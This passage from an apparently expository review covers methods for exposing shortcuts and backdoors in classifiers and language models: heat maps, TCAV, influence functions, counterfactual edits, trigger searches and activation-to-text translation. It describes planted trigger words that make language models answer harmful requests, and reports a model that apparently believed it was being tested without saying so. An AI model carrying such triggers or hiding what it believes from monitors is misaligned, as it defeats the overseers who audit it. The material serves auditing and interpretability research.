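| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average of gradients with added noise) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop (passes back only positive gradients) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag both for models that used it as a shortcut and for models that did not use it. With dogs, the heat maps from the two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart. A heat map that highlights a watermark on a meme is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark.

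On X-rays of hands without a tag, the heat maps of the shortcut and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. By their own scale, though, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. But a developer normally has no shortcut-free copy to compare against, and a difference between two maps does not identify the tag as the cause.

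None of these methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Of the three cues, the blur is the most similar to text length because it covers a large area. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the blur. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

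| Explanation | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection.

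The last row refers to influence functions, which estimate how the error on one test example would change if a particular training example were given more weight. They revealed the planted cues only when the test picture also contained those cues. They might still be better than a heat map for detecting reliance on text length. If the most influential examples for a long, harmless meme were long rants on unrelated subjects, that would suggest the classifier was relying on length.

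*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this.

### Tests on models that combine pictures and text

Shortcuts that involve both image and text are harder to explain. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with grids of coloured shapes and questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In one dataset, other red squares appear elsewhere in the grid, so a model has to find the circle. In the other, all the red squares are left of the circle, so a model only has to count them.

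The researchers trained two models with the same architecture, one to use the positions and one to use the shortcut. Both were almost always right on their own dataset. An accurate explanation should give weight to the blue circle and the words "left of" only for the first model, but widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two models. The same problem could arise with memes. A heat map that highlights both the skunk and "love the way you smell today" does not show that the classifier combined them to detect the insult, since it may have scored each separately.

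A newer method did much better with rare, visible shortcuts. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) first use generative models to edit the picture and the text until the prediction changes. They then measure how the original picture, the original text and their combination each affect the output. If these three numbers are unusual compared with those for the training examples, a person reviews the case along with the edits.

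The researchers tested this on classifiers built from Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model. In one dataset, a corner mark on 2% of handwritten digit images revealed the label. In another, a hospital marker on 6% of chest X-rays indicated an abnormal result. The method ranked cases that relied on the shortcut above others with an AUROC of 0.987 for digits and 1.000 for X-rays. The edited regions also closely matched the marks, with an overlap of 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, measured as a share of the total area covered by either.

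These scores depend partly on the shortcuts being rare, since the method looks for unusual cases. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss common shortcuts. If a meme classifier used text length for most of its predictions, reliance on length would look normal.

### Finding a trigger without the training data

An auditor who suspects a backdoor may have the model but not its training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied this case in 2026 with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A planted word made the models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. In their setup, the auditor knew the attacker's aim and could inspect the weights, but had to find the word.

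One method added thousands of candidate words to harmful requests, one at a time, and counted how many requests the model answered. The planted word often ranked high, but many others worked too, because the attack had made the models easier to manipulate in general. In one model, the planted word ranked near the middle. A search that used gradients to build an effective string never recovered the trigger. The researchers then measured curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes, because they expected a planted word to disrupt refusals more abruptly. Measuring curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

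An auditor could add each candidate word to hateful memes and count how many the meme classifier then labels "harmless". Besides any trigger word, the resulting list would probably include ordinary words that predict the harmless label, as "mcdonald" does in MAMI. A trigger in the picture would be harder to find because there are far more possible marks, sizes and positions than words.

A trigger can also be a topic. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a language model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a request was about fruit. To recover the topic, they gave the model unrelated requests and calculated which features of a sparse autoencoder would make this reply more likely. The top two features were about fruit and harvests. They recovered the triggers of all three models of this kind, including one whose trigger the person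 searching did not know beforehand.

The reply about fruit reveals the topic, but the method also worked when the reply was only "I won't answer". It failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and the researchers could not work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. A meme classifier's "harmless" label would provide even less information than that warning.

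Another approach translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Auditing agents with this tool were better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without the model's training data. A description can contain false statements even when the reconstruction is accurate, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

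### Can a model's written reason be trusted?

A vision-language model can explain its label in words, which are easier to read than a heat map. But the explanation is another output of the model, and it may leave out a shortcut that determined the label. For example, the two older models that called a neutral meme hateful justified the label by describing an attack that the meme did not contain.

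Reasoning written before the verdict may be more informative, but newer models depend on it less. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Labelling a short meme probably takes fewer steps than solving the problems in such tests, so a model may need no written reasoning to do it.

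Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into words, and the translations suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These cases concern a chat model's beliefs about its situation, not meme classification, but they show that a model can leave out relevant information.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic's team has shifted from seeking a full account of how neural networks work to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring what models do not put into words. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey thinks translating activations into text is promising but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

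Researchers can test a model's written explanation by checking whether it predicts how the verdict changes when they edit the meme. If the stated reason for flagging a meme is an insult, replacing the insult with a harmless word should change the verdict, and adding a neutral sentence should not. If the neutral sentence changes the verdict and the new explanation still mentions only the meme's content, the explanation omits something that affected the verdict.
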